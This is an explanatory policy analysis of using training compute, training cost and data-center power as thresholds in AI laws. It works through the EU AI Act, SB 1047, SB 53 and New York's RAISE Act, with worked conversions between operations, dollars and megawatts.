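# Training cost and data-center power as triggers for regulating or halting frontier AI, compared with counting operations

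## What do operations, dollars and megawatts measure, and how do they convert?

An input trigger is a rule that takes effect when the amount of something used to develop an artificial intelligence (AI) system passes a set level. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while training a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a large body of data well. Money and electricity are the obvious alternatives. A law could attach duties to any model that cost more than a given sum to train, and a regulator could cap the megawatts that a data center draws for AI work. All three quantities rise together as training runs grow, but the conversion rates between them depend on the chip, the rental market and the skill of the engineers, all of which change.

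Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and manage its risks. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it had to report their plans, security measures and test results to the government, until President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

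### Why regulators use inputs

A regulator would rather know how dangerous a model is than how much went into it, but some precautions have to be in place before there is a model to test. For example, a model worth stealing needs good security during training as well as afterward. This is a large part of the case for counting operations in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Heim and Koessler argue that forecasts of a planned model's capabilities are still unreliable, whereas a developer can calculate the number of operations in advance from the model's design and the amount of data. Developers already do this because they have to budget for large runs, which tie up tens of thousands of chips. The same reasoning applies to money and power, since the developer has to arrange both before the run begins.

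*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research service, proposes that a developer should notify the Commission when it commits resources to pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. The developer is in effect making a purchase at that point, so it should also have a dollar figure.

Operations are linked to danger through several steps. More training computation lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks. More able models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail, partly because more people come to rely on them. Each of these steps is imprecise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington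 Journal of Law & Technology, gives the example of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic problems, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. A regulator could not have predicted where that jump would come from the smooth curve for loss. Heim and Koessler accept the point and call training computation only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

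Crude filters of this kind are common elsewhere in law. Heim and Koessler mention ecological assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and proceed to a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. A platform with 46 million users need not be more harmful than one with 44 million, and officials use the number only to decide where to look first.

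### Scrutiny and halts

The consequence of crossing a threshold matters as much as the unit used to set it. Under a trigger for scrutiny, a developer that crosses the threshold must produce information by notifying someone, running tests and reporting incidents. A trigger for a halt requires the developer to stop the training run or not begin it.

Nearly all published defences of operation thresholds defend the milder kind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler suggest that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. They would let an operation count trigger some precautions, such as security measures, if the developer can drop them later should the model turn out to be harmless. They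 would also allow firmer rules where the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies reach it, such as requiring large cloud providers to check their customers' identities.

By that rule, a halt is about the worst response to tie to a crude measure, because it is expensive and final. It also removes a way to correct mistakes. The AI Act lets the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and test results are the natural evidence, but a developer barred from training has no model to test.

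One reply is that if the danger arises during training, or if tests cannot yet tell safe models from unsafe ones, waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late, and an input is the only thing left to regulate. A better choice of unit will not settle that dispute about AI risk, but anyone who accepts the reply should hold the unit to a higher standard. If a threshold for scrutiny is off by a factor of two, it creates some unnecessary paperwork or lets some models escape review. The same error in a threshold for a halt stops a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or lets through the one the rule was meant to stop. A halt also gives developers a much stronger reason to structure their projects to fall just under the threshold.

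### Five tests for a measure

Heim and Koessler judge a measure by six features. It should track risk, be easy to measure and be hard to circumvent. A developer or regulator should be able to know it before development and deployment, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Finally, it should track cost, so that the rule falls on companies that can afford to comply. For a comparison between operations, dollars and megawatts, a slightly different list is more useful:

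- Link to risk: how well does the quantity predict what the finished model can do, and so what harm it could cause?
- Observability: can someone measure the quantity cheaply, and can anyone outside the company check the figure?
- Stability over time: does the same number still pick out the same sort of model a few years later?
- Resistance to gaming: can a developer get under the line without giving up the capability?
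- Early availability: is the figure known before the run, or at least during it?

Cost-tracking drops out because cost is now one of the candidates.

Heim and Koessler also rank eleven possible measures in a table they describe as a first pass. Five of its rows follow as examples.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before development | Externally verifiable | Correlation with cost |
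|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

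Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is better than the other measures on almost every criterion except the most important one, how closely it tracks risk. Capability evaluations track risk more closely, but a company can choose which tests to run or train a model to do badly on them.

Cost appears in this table only as a column, where a high correlation with cost counts in another measure's favor. The table doesn't rate cost itself on verifiability or resistance to gaming, and it omits electricity. It therefore supports choosing operations over parameters, user counts and evaluations, but doesn't show whether operations are better than cost or electricity use. The comparison with cost matters because, if the case for operations is partly that they single out rich developers, a threshold in dollars does that directly and continues to do so as chips get cheaper.

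Better hardware weakens a threshold set in dollars or megawatts, but not one set in operations. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware does not change what a given number of operations can produce; it only lets more companies afford them. They therefore find the AI Act's instruction to update its threshold in light of "increased hardware efficiency" ambiguous, and possibly a misunderstanding. The instruction would make sense for a threshold in dollars or megawatts, because better hardware performs more operations per dollar and per megawatt. Better algorithms weaken all three kinds of threshold, because they reduce the operations needed for a given capability.

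### What each unit counts

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would carry out about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has traveled. In that analogy, the chip's speed is the car's speed, energy is the fuel burned, power is the rate at which the engine burns it, and cost is what the driver pays to rent the car.

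Erben and colleagues explain two ways to calculate the total number of operations. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The second uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. This second method connects operations to money and electricity, because the rental bill and the power estimate are also calculated from a log of chips and hours.

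Deciding which operations to include is harder. After pre-training, developers train a model further in what is called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). They may also use other models to write training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of for a big model was 14%. They also thought it impractical to recount after every adjustment. The AI Act instead refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and one of its recitals mentions synthetic data and fine-tuning. A year after Heim and Koessler, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default everything that contributes directly to changes in the deployed model's parameters. They warn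 that the phases have begun to merge, and that pre-training compute has become less correlated with capability as a result. Two honest developers with identical models could therefore report different totals if they followed different definitions.

A dollar measure also depends on which expenses count. The simplest measure includes only the price of renting the chips for the final training run. Cloud companies rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that most developers use, and charge by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU running for one hour. Heim and Koessler use this narrow measure in their cost figures, which leave out staff and any computing beyond pre-training.

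Power is the rate of electricity use at a given moment, measured in kilowatts or megawatts. Energy is the amount used over a period, measured in kilowatt-hours or, for something the size of a training run, gigawatt-hours (GWh). One megawatt for a thousand hours is one gigawatt-hour. IT power is what the computers draw, and facility power adds cooling and the losses in the site's electrical equipment, so a 50-megawatt limit allows more chips if it applies only to IT power.

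### The conversions

Four formulas connect the measures:

- GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)
- cost = GPU-hours × hourly price
- energy = GPU-hours × facility power per chip
- average power = energy ÷ duration

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. The factor of 3,600 converts between seconds and hours.

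A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American order, would take about 69 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. This assumes a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization, so each chip completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. The run would cost $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour and use 97 GWh at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, about 32,000 chips would draw an average of 45 megawatts.

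Operations, dollars and kilowatt-hours are each the number of GPU-hours multiplied by some factor, so the conversion between them changes when one factor changes and the others do not. For example, a run of 10^26 operations takes 93 million GPU-hours, $185 million and 130 GWh at 30% utilization, but 56 million GPU-hours, $111 million and 78 GWh at 50%. A $150 million threshold would apply to the less competent developer, at 30%, but not the better one, at 50%, though both end up with the same model.

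### Checking the inputs

The peak speed is reliable enough for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, where Nvidia rates the H100 at 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s. But the chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and developers can do much of a training run in that format. Under the American order, an operation counts the same whatever the size of the numbers. Moving the whole run to 8-bit arithmetic would therefore leave the count at 10^26 but halve the cost and the electricity used, if utilization stayed the same.

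This may explain why Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at $70 million, half the figure above. Their hourly price of $1.80, which they call "rather optimistic", is only slightly lower, so most of the gap must come from the number of GPU-hours. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million GPU-hours, and to finish in that time each chip would have to sustain 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is 71% of the 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high for a large run, or about 36% of the 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. Either way, two reasonable estimates of the same run on the same chip differ by a factor of two.

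The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is roughly double the 700 watts that an H100 chip alone can draw. Nvidia's eight-chip server, with its processors, memory, fans and networking, uses up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip. Cooling and electrical losses in an efficient building add perhaps a tenth. These are maximum ratings, so average use is probably somewhat lower.

The hourly price is the least settled input. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, surveys what cloud companies charge. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows a composite H100 price close to $2.80 an hour through the first months of 2026. One-year contracts were cheaper, at $2.10 to $2.70 in April, up from $1.45 to $1.95 six months earlier. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the firm put the rise at about 40% and attributed it to a surge in demand for AI services. So $2 is a fair round number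 for the period as a whole, but a developer who signed in October 2025 would have paid between $101 million and $135 million for the run in the example, and one who signed in April 2026 between $146 million and $188 million. Chip prices have fallen over the longer run, but they rose over those six months, which would have made a fixed dollar threshold stricter without any decision by regulators to tighten it.

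45 megawatts is large but not extreme. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts estimates by the research group Epoch AI up to August 2026, in which the largest training run drew over 100 megawatts on average.

### The same run on a newer chip

Nvidia's B200 is one generation newer than the H100. Its 16-bit peak is about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 2.25 H100-equivalents, a unit commonly used to add up hardware of different ages. Nvidia rates the eight-chip server at about 14.3 kilowatts, which by the same reasoning as before implies close to 2 kilowatts per chip for the whole facility. SemiAnalysis gives a composite rental price of $3.68 an hour for April 2026. With utilization again at 40%, the conversions are as follows.

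| 10^26 FLOP | H100 at $2.00 | H100 at $2.82 | B200 at $3.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 69 million | 69 million | 31 million |
| Cost | $139 million | $196 million | $114 million |
| Energy | 97 GWh | 97 GWh | 62 GWh |
| Chips for a 90-day run | 32,000 | 32,000 | 14,000 |
| Average power over 90 days | 45 MW | 45 MW | 29 MW |

The second and third columns are the fair comparison because they use composite prices from about the same time. Going from the older chip to the newer one cuts the cost by 42% and the energy by 37% for the same number of operations. A cap of 45 megawatts for 90 days, meant to stop training runs at 10^26 FLOP on the older chip, would therefore allow almost 1.6 × 10^26 on the newer one. These figures all assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic on the B200, the run might cost $57 million and draw 14 megawatts, a drop from the first column of nearly 60%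 in cost and more than two thirds in power.

Dollars can also be converted into megawatts directly, without going through operations, because data center companies often quote revenue per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects such figures, prompted by a statement from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. That matches what the cloud company CoreWeave reports for contracts of three to six months. For five-year contracts, the range is $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The example above works out at $12.5 million per megawatt-year for the H100 at $2 an hour and $16 million for the B200, both within the five-year range. At the short-contract rate, the 97 GWh of the H100 run would correspond to over $400 million. Some of that gap probably reflects newer hardware, which does more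 work per megawatt, but contract length alone seems able to change the price by a factor of two or more. A rule that treated dollars and megawatts as equivalent would have to specify the kind of contract.

### Rates and totals

Operations, dollars and gigawatt-hours measure totals that grow for as long as a training run continues. Megawatts measure the rate of energy use, which does not increase just because a run lasts longer. A power limit therefore restricts how fast a developer can train but does not, by itself, limit the total amount of training.

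On H100s, 10^26 FLOP takes 135 megawatts if the developer wants to finish in 30 days, 45 megawatts over 90 days, and 11 megawatts over a year. A site that never exceeded 45 megawatts could reach 4 × 10^26 FLOP by running for the whole year. A model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished, so a power limit would deter some long runs in practice. That deterrent depends on how fast competitors are moving, so it would be weaker under a general halt, when they would be moving slowly too.

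The American order contained a rule of this second type. Besides setting a threshold of 10^26 operations for models, it required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler note that such a rule applies to owning machines, which the owner can use for inference (running finished models for customers) as well as for training. Power limits also cover both uses, since a data center that serves a popular chatbot can draw as many megawatts as one that trains its successor. An operation count for a particular training run excludes the computing used to serve the chatbot.

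For a halt, a limit on power has a practical advantage over a limit on a total, because it applies from the first hour and an inspector can check it with a single reading. A limit on a total takes effect only near the end of a run, and to check it an inspector has to know when the run began and add up everything since. A developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP also keeps a model practically as capable as one just over the limit. To limit the size of a run as well, the rule needs a maximum duration, or a cap on energy in place of power. For the H100 run in the example, that energy cap would be 97 GWh, and the regulator would have to lower it to 62 GWh once developers had moved to the B200.

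## How did the hundred-million-dollar line in SB 1047 work, and what replaced it?

Training cost has come closer than data-center power to defining which AI models a law covers. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. New York's legislature passed a similar test in 2025 and then replaced it. Both states now combine the operation count with a developer's annual revenue.

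State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. The developer would then have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and hire an auditor every year. These requirements mostly concerned scrutiny, but the bill would also have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The March 20 version came closer to a halt. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), developers who could not rule out hazardous capabilities in advance could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

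### From "or" to "and"

The March text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The second criterion meant that the bill still applied if a developer used better algorithms to match a 10^26 model with only 3 × 10^25 operations. But the developer's duties began before training, when nobody can be sure how well a model will perform.

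On June 5, 2024, Wiener amended the definition, dropping the comparison of capabilities and adding a cost test. A model now had to exceed both the operation count and the dollar amount. The bill changed twice more that summer, mainly in how it treated fine-tuned models.

| Version of SB 1047 | Newly trained models covered | Fine-tuned models that count as new |
|---|---|---|
| March 20, 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar capability | No threshold |
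| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | More than 25% of the original model's operations |
| June 18 (committee proposal) | The same, priced at the start of training | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August, as passed | The same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

The June 5 amendment narrowed the bill's coverage in two ways. It immediately excluded efficient models that matched a 10^26-operation model with less computing, and it could later exclude models above 10^26 operations if computing became cheap enough. Because a model had to exceed both the operation and cost limits to be covered, the effective threshold was the higher of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million buys. On H100 chips at $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million and $100 million buys only 7.2 × 10^25, so the threshold is 10^26.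 On B200 chips with 8-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations might cost $57 million, and $100 million would buy about 1.75 × 10^26. A developer could then train a model with 75% more than 10^26 operations without being covered.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the amendment "The Big Flip" and said the 10^26 requirement was effectively dead. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a training run of that size cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. As Mowshowitz paraphrased it, the old definition compared a model with what 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. It would have covered more models each year as algorithms improved, whereas the new definition would stop covering some models as computing became cheaper.

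Even so, Mowshowitz expected the practical loss to be small. He reasoned that by the time $100 million bought much more than 10^26 operations, someone else would already have trained a bigger model. The bill also still contained a "limited duty exemption" for models that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, so falling below the line would have saved a trailing developer only some paperwork.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, proposed abolishing that exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer would have to certify a model as harmless before it existed, and the committee agreed that this was confusing. Without the exemption, whether a developer had duties depended only on the two thresholds, so where the dollar line was set mattered more than Mowshowitz had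 assumed.

### The wording of the cost test

*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's database of AI legislation, reproduces the text that passed. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". The words "of which" refer to the computing, so salaries, data and offices did not count. The text does not mention failed runs or early experiments, so whether their cost counted is open to dispute.

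The developer had to calculate the cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute", so a company that owned its chips or had negotiated a large discount had to value its computing at what an average customer would pay. This prevented a rich company from escaping regulation through low internal costs, and regulators did not need to see the company's contracts. But the bill did not specify which prices to average, and rental prices differ by chip, contract length and country. It also did not make clear whether to price the GPU-hours the developer used or the operations themselves, which matters if a company uses its chips inefficiently.

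The relevant price of computing was the one "at the start of training". The June 5 text had used "at the time of training", which could mean any day in a run lasting months. Fixing the date helped because the developer's duties began before the run did. A developer could multiply the planned computing by that day's price to find out whether the run would cross the hundred-million-dollar line, and later price changes would not affect the result.

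The cost also had to be "reasonably assessed by the developer". The developer would have done the calculation itself, and no official would have published a price or approved the result. Because the assessment had to be reasonable, the attorney general, who would have enforced the law, could have challenged it in court. A developer who used the cheapest quote on the market would have been vulnerable to a challenge, but one who estimated $95 million would have been fairly safe, because two honest estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two.

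The computing cost also capped the fines, at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Mowshowitz welcomed the use of market prices to calculate it because this stopped companies from understating what a model had cost them. An operation count would have to be converted into dollars before it could be used to set a fine.

Finally, from January 2026 the state would have adjusted the dollar amounts every year for inflation, using California's consumer price index and rounding to the nearest $100. Inflation of 3% would have raised the $100 million line to $103 million. The index tracks prices such as rent and groceries, which have little to do with the price of AI chips. In a normal year it would have raised the line even if computing had become cheaper and larger models were already falling below it. Rounding to the nearest $100 also implies far more precision than the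 underlying cost estimate could have.

### The rule for fine-tuned models

The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, to settle who was responsible for a model that one company built and another modified. Under the final text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, created a new covered model and took on the duties of its developer.

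The $10 million figure would have had little effect on this rule. At $139 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. The price of computing would have had to fall by about three quarters before the dollar test excluded anyone who met the operation threshold.

A more serious problem was that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with little computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked specifications indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 13 trillion tokens, and company guidance suggesting that fine-tuning could alter a model with just 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Under the June proposal, the original developer remained responsible for anything that others did to the model with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer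 could guarantee safety across that range.

The final version may have removed this responsibility by accident. The original developer stayed responsible for any "covered model derivative", which included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. Perhaps the drafters wanted to spare developers from answering for small changes by strangers, in which case they exempted the kind of modification that the committee had found hardest to control.

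### Who could change the numbers

From 2027, the final text would have let California's Government Operations Agency replace both operation counts by regulation. The existing counts would have stayed in force until the agency acted. It could not have changed the dollar amounts. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented this limit as a safeguard, writing that the $100 million threshold was "baked into the definition" and that only the legislature could alter it.

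Because the bill joined the two tests with "and", the agency could raise the threshold but could effectively lower it only to the number of operations that $100 million bought, or 7.2 × 10^25 in this example. If it raised the count to 10^27, the bill would cover fewer models. If it lowered the count to 10^25, the bill would still exclude every model that cost less than $100 million, and at the prices above a 10^25 run costs about $14 million.

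The committee thought a much lower threshold might be needed. It wrote in its analysis that it was "not unthinkable" that a model trained with 10^25 operations would one day be capable of critical harm, and gave this as a reason to let regulators update the definition. It also acknowledged that the legislature might have to step in if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. So the bill's drafters knew about the problem and decided that a firm promise to small companies was worth the risk.

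### Why the sponsors wanted a dollar figure

Wiener stressed that SB 1047 applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning, which would exempt most startups, as reported in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). On the blog Inside Global Tech, lawyers at the firm Covington also described the financial test as designed to exclude small companies' models.

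In mid-2024 the operation count already excluded these companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the threshold at roughly ten times the computing used for any existing model, and few startups could afford even a tenth of that. The dollar figure mainly helped them see that they were exempt. Any founder knows whether the company is about to spend $100 million, but few people can judge how much computing 10^26 operations is. Even lawyers and legislative staff get the unit wrong. The legal blog Inside Global Tech and a later analysis by the same Assembly committee both describe the threshold in operations per second instead of total operations.

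Wiener's summary slightly simplified the bill. The $100 million threshold applied to each model separately, so a company could have spent $90 million on each of ten models without taking on any duties under it. The bill also measured cost by a calculated market value, which could be well above what the company had paid.

Opposition continued despite the dollar figure. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the figure should at least have settled the complaint that some developers were too small to comply, since nobody spending $100 million on a single model could credibly claim that.

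### The veto and the defense of thresholds

Newsom's objection applied equally to dollars and operations. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed" to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks. A law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", he wrote, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill took no account of where a system was used or whether it handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

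Wiener's June amendment, which added the reassurance for startups, had also made the bill more vulnerable to the first of these complaints by removing the only part of the definition that didn't depend on size. The March definition would have covered a smaller model if it matched a 10^26-operation model on general benchmarks, though it would still have missed a specialized model that was dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere.

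Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the following month, replied to Newsom that thresholds are for risks that no current model poses but the next generation might, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most computing, so these abilities would probably appear in such models first. Regulators should therefore use operations to choose which models to test, and restrict a model only if the tests show a danger. Without some threshold, every new model would need expensive tests, which would hurt startups more than SB 1047 would have. The article did not defend dollar thresholds in the same way, and described the money spent on a model as less closely related to performance than operations are.

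Newsom also suggested regulating AI according to its use. Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a government cannot enforce rules about what people do with an unsafe system once a developer has built it, so precautions have to come during development.

Transformer and Newsom could both be right, since they were concerned with different stages. Large models may be the first to acquire a dangerous ability, and smaller ones may acquire it a few years later as algorithms improve. Transformer explicitly did not address the later stage. A fixed dollar line also works worst at that stage, because cheaper computing and better algorithms both weaken it.

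### New York's version

New York legislators revived the cost test the next spring in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, and both houses had passed an amended version by July. The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which contains three tests of computing cost:

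- A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million.
- A model made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model also counts, if its own compute cost exceeds $5 million.
- A large developer, the only kind with duties, must have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models in total.

Knowledge distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often by using the larger one's answers as training data. It can transfer much of the larger model's ability for a small fraction of the cost, so the smaller model would fall below both an operation threshold and a $100 million line. The $5 million test was an attempt to cover such models.

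The third test, total spending, largely reopened that gap for companies that only distilled models. It added nothing for a company that had trained an original frontier model, because that company had already spent over $100 million. A company that distilled a single rival model for $6 million had a frontier model under the act, but no duties. It would have had to make 17 such models to become a large developer.

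New York also defined the cost more tightly than California had. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as Bores introduced it, counted computing "used in training a model" at average market prices. The version that passed counted only "the final training run", at average published prices. An outsider can look up published prices. Limiting the count to the final run avoids arguments about whether to count failed experiments, but it leaves out real spending.

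Other changes made the figure harder for the state to check. The introduced bill required large developers to report their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and set fines at up to 5% of that total, or 15% for repeat violations. The version that passed does not require the report, and caps fines at $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. It also lacks California's inflation adjustment and gives no agency the power to change the thresholds.

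### From training cost to revenue

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on regulating frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they recommended that any compute threshold serve only as an easy first filter. They compared several measures of a model's inputs and preferred counting operations, because others, including monetary cost, are "difficult to calibrate across different developers". They also urged lawmakers to keep the ability to change both the measure and the threshold number.

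Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first used only the threshold of 10^26 operations. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that a large developer must also have annual gross revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used in a transparency proposal earlier that month. In *SB 53* (2025), the committee quoted the experts' doubts about relying on compute alone and said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller startups.

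By September the figure was $500 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Another took away the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered and replaced it with yearly recommendations to the legislature. Newsom signed the bill that month.

New York followed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the text containing the three cost tests with definitions close to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the two laws as identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers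 in New York's. It lists the revenue test under "Cost Threshold", although the test measures a company's revenue rather than the cost of its models.

Neither committee analysis explains why legislators chose revenue instead of returning to training cost. The experts' remark about calibration is the closest thing to a documented reason. But revenue has practical advantages. Companies already calculate it, and tax authorities and often auditors check it. The laws use the previous calendar year's figure, so a developer knows its status before it starts to train. Because the revenue threshold applies to the whole company, nobody has to decide which GPU-hours belong to which model.

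The new revenue test also differs in that it affects only how much a company has to do. SB 1047 used the price of computing to help determine which models it covered, whereas the two new laws define a frontier model by operation count alone, whatever chips cost. In California, a developer that meets only the operation threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. One that also has more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a detailed framework for managing catastrophic risks.

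Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance, which was the sponsors' concern from the beginning, but a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell has only the basic duties, even if it trains the most capable model in the world. A retailer with large sales would have the full set as soon as it trained one model above 10^26 operations. Revenue also doesn't measure anything about a particular training run, so a regulator could not use it to decide when to stop one.

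### Cost and energy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act mentions operations, money and electricity together but does not give them equal weight. Besides the presumption at 10^25 operations, *Article 51* lets the European Commission designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if their capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider in designating a model, including the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the computation used for training.

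According to the text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, officials can either count the operations directly or infer the amount of computation from "a combination of other variables", including estimates of what the training cost, how long it took and how much energy it used. Cost and energy are therefore evidence of how many operations a developer used, and neither has a threshold that triggers anything by itself.

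The word "combination" is sensible because one of these figures is rarely enough. The same amount of electricity yields almost 60% more operations on B200 chips than on H100s, so officials would also need to know which chips the developer used and how efficiently it used them.

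## Which spending counts as the cost of training, and who can check it?

The AI Act's annex lists the estimated cost of training as evidence but doesn't define it, and at least four figures could fit the term. The narrowest is the price of renting enough chips for the final training run. A developer that owns its chips could instead count the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. A broader figure adds the cost of computing for experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning, and the broadest also includes staff and data.

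Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated most of these. To calculate the owner's cost, they assumed that AI hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, and charged each run for the value lost during the hours it used. On that basis, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train, although the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. Estimates based on public rental prices were about twice as high on average. Few large developers pay those prices, because most own their chips or negotiate private deals.

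The owner's cost also falls as the chips age. By this method, a developer training on two-year-old chips would report roughly half what it would have reported for the same model and GPU-hours when the chips were new.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that all the computing used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. In the four models they studied most closely, research staff, including their stock compensation, accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, and electricity for only 2% to 6%. The table applies these ratios to the earlier example of 10^26 operations on H100 chips at $2 an hour. The last row combines the extremes of two ranges, so its range is probably too wide. No row includes payments for data.

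| What counts | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP model |
|---|---|
| Final run, at the owner's cost | $70 million |
| Final run, at rental prices | $139 million |
| All computing for the model, at rental prices | $167 million to $556 million |
| All computing at the owner's cost, plus research staff | $117 million to $545 million |

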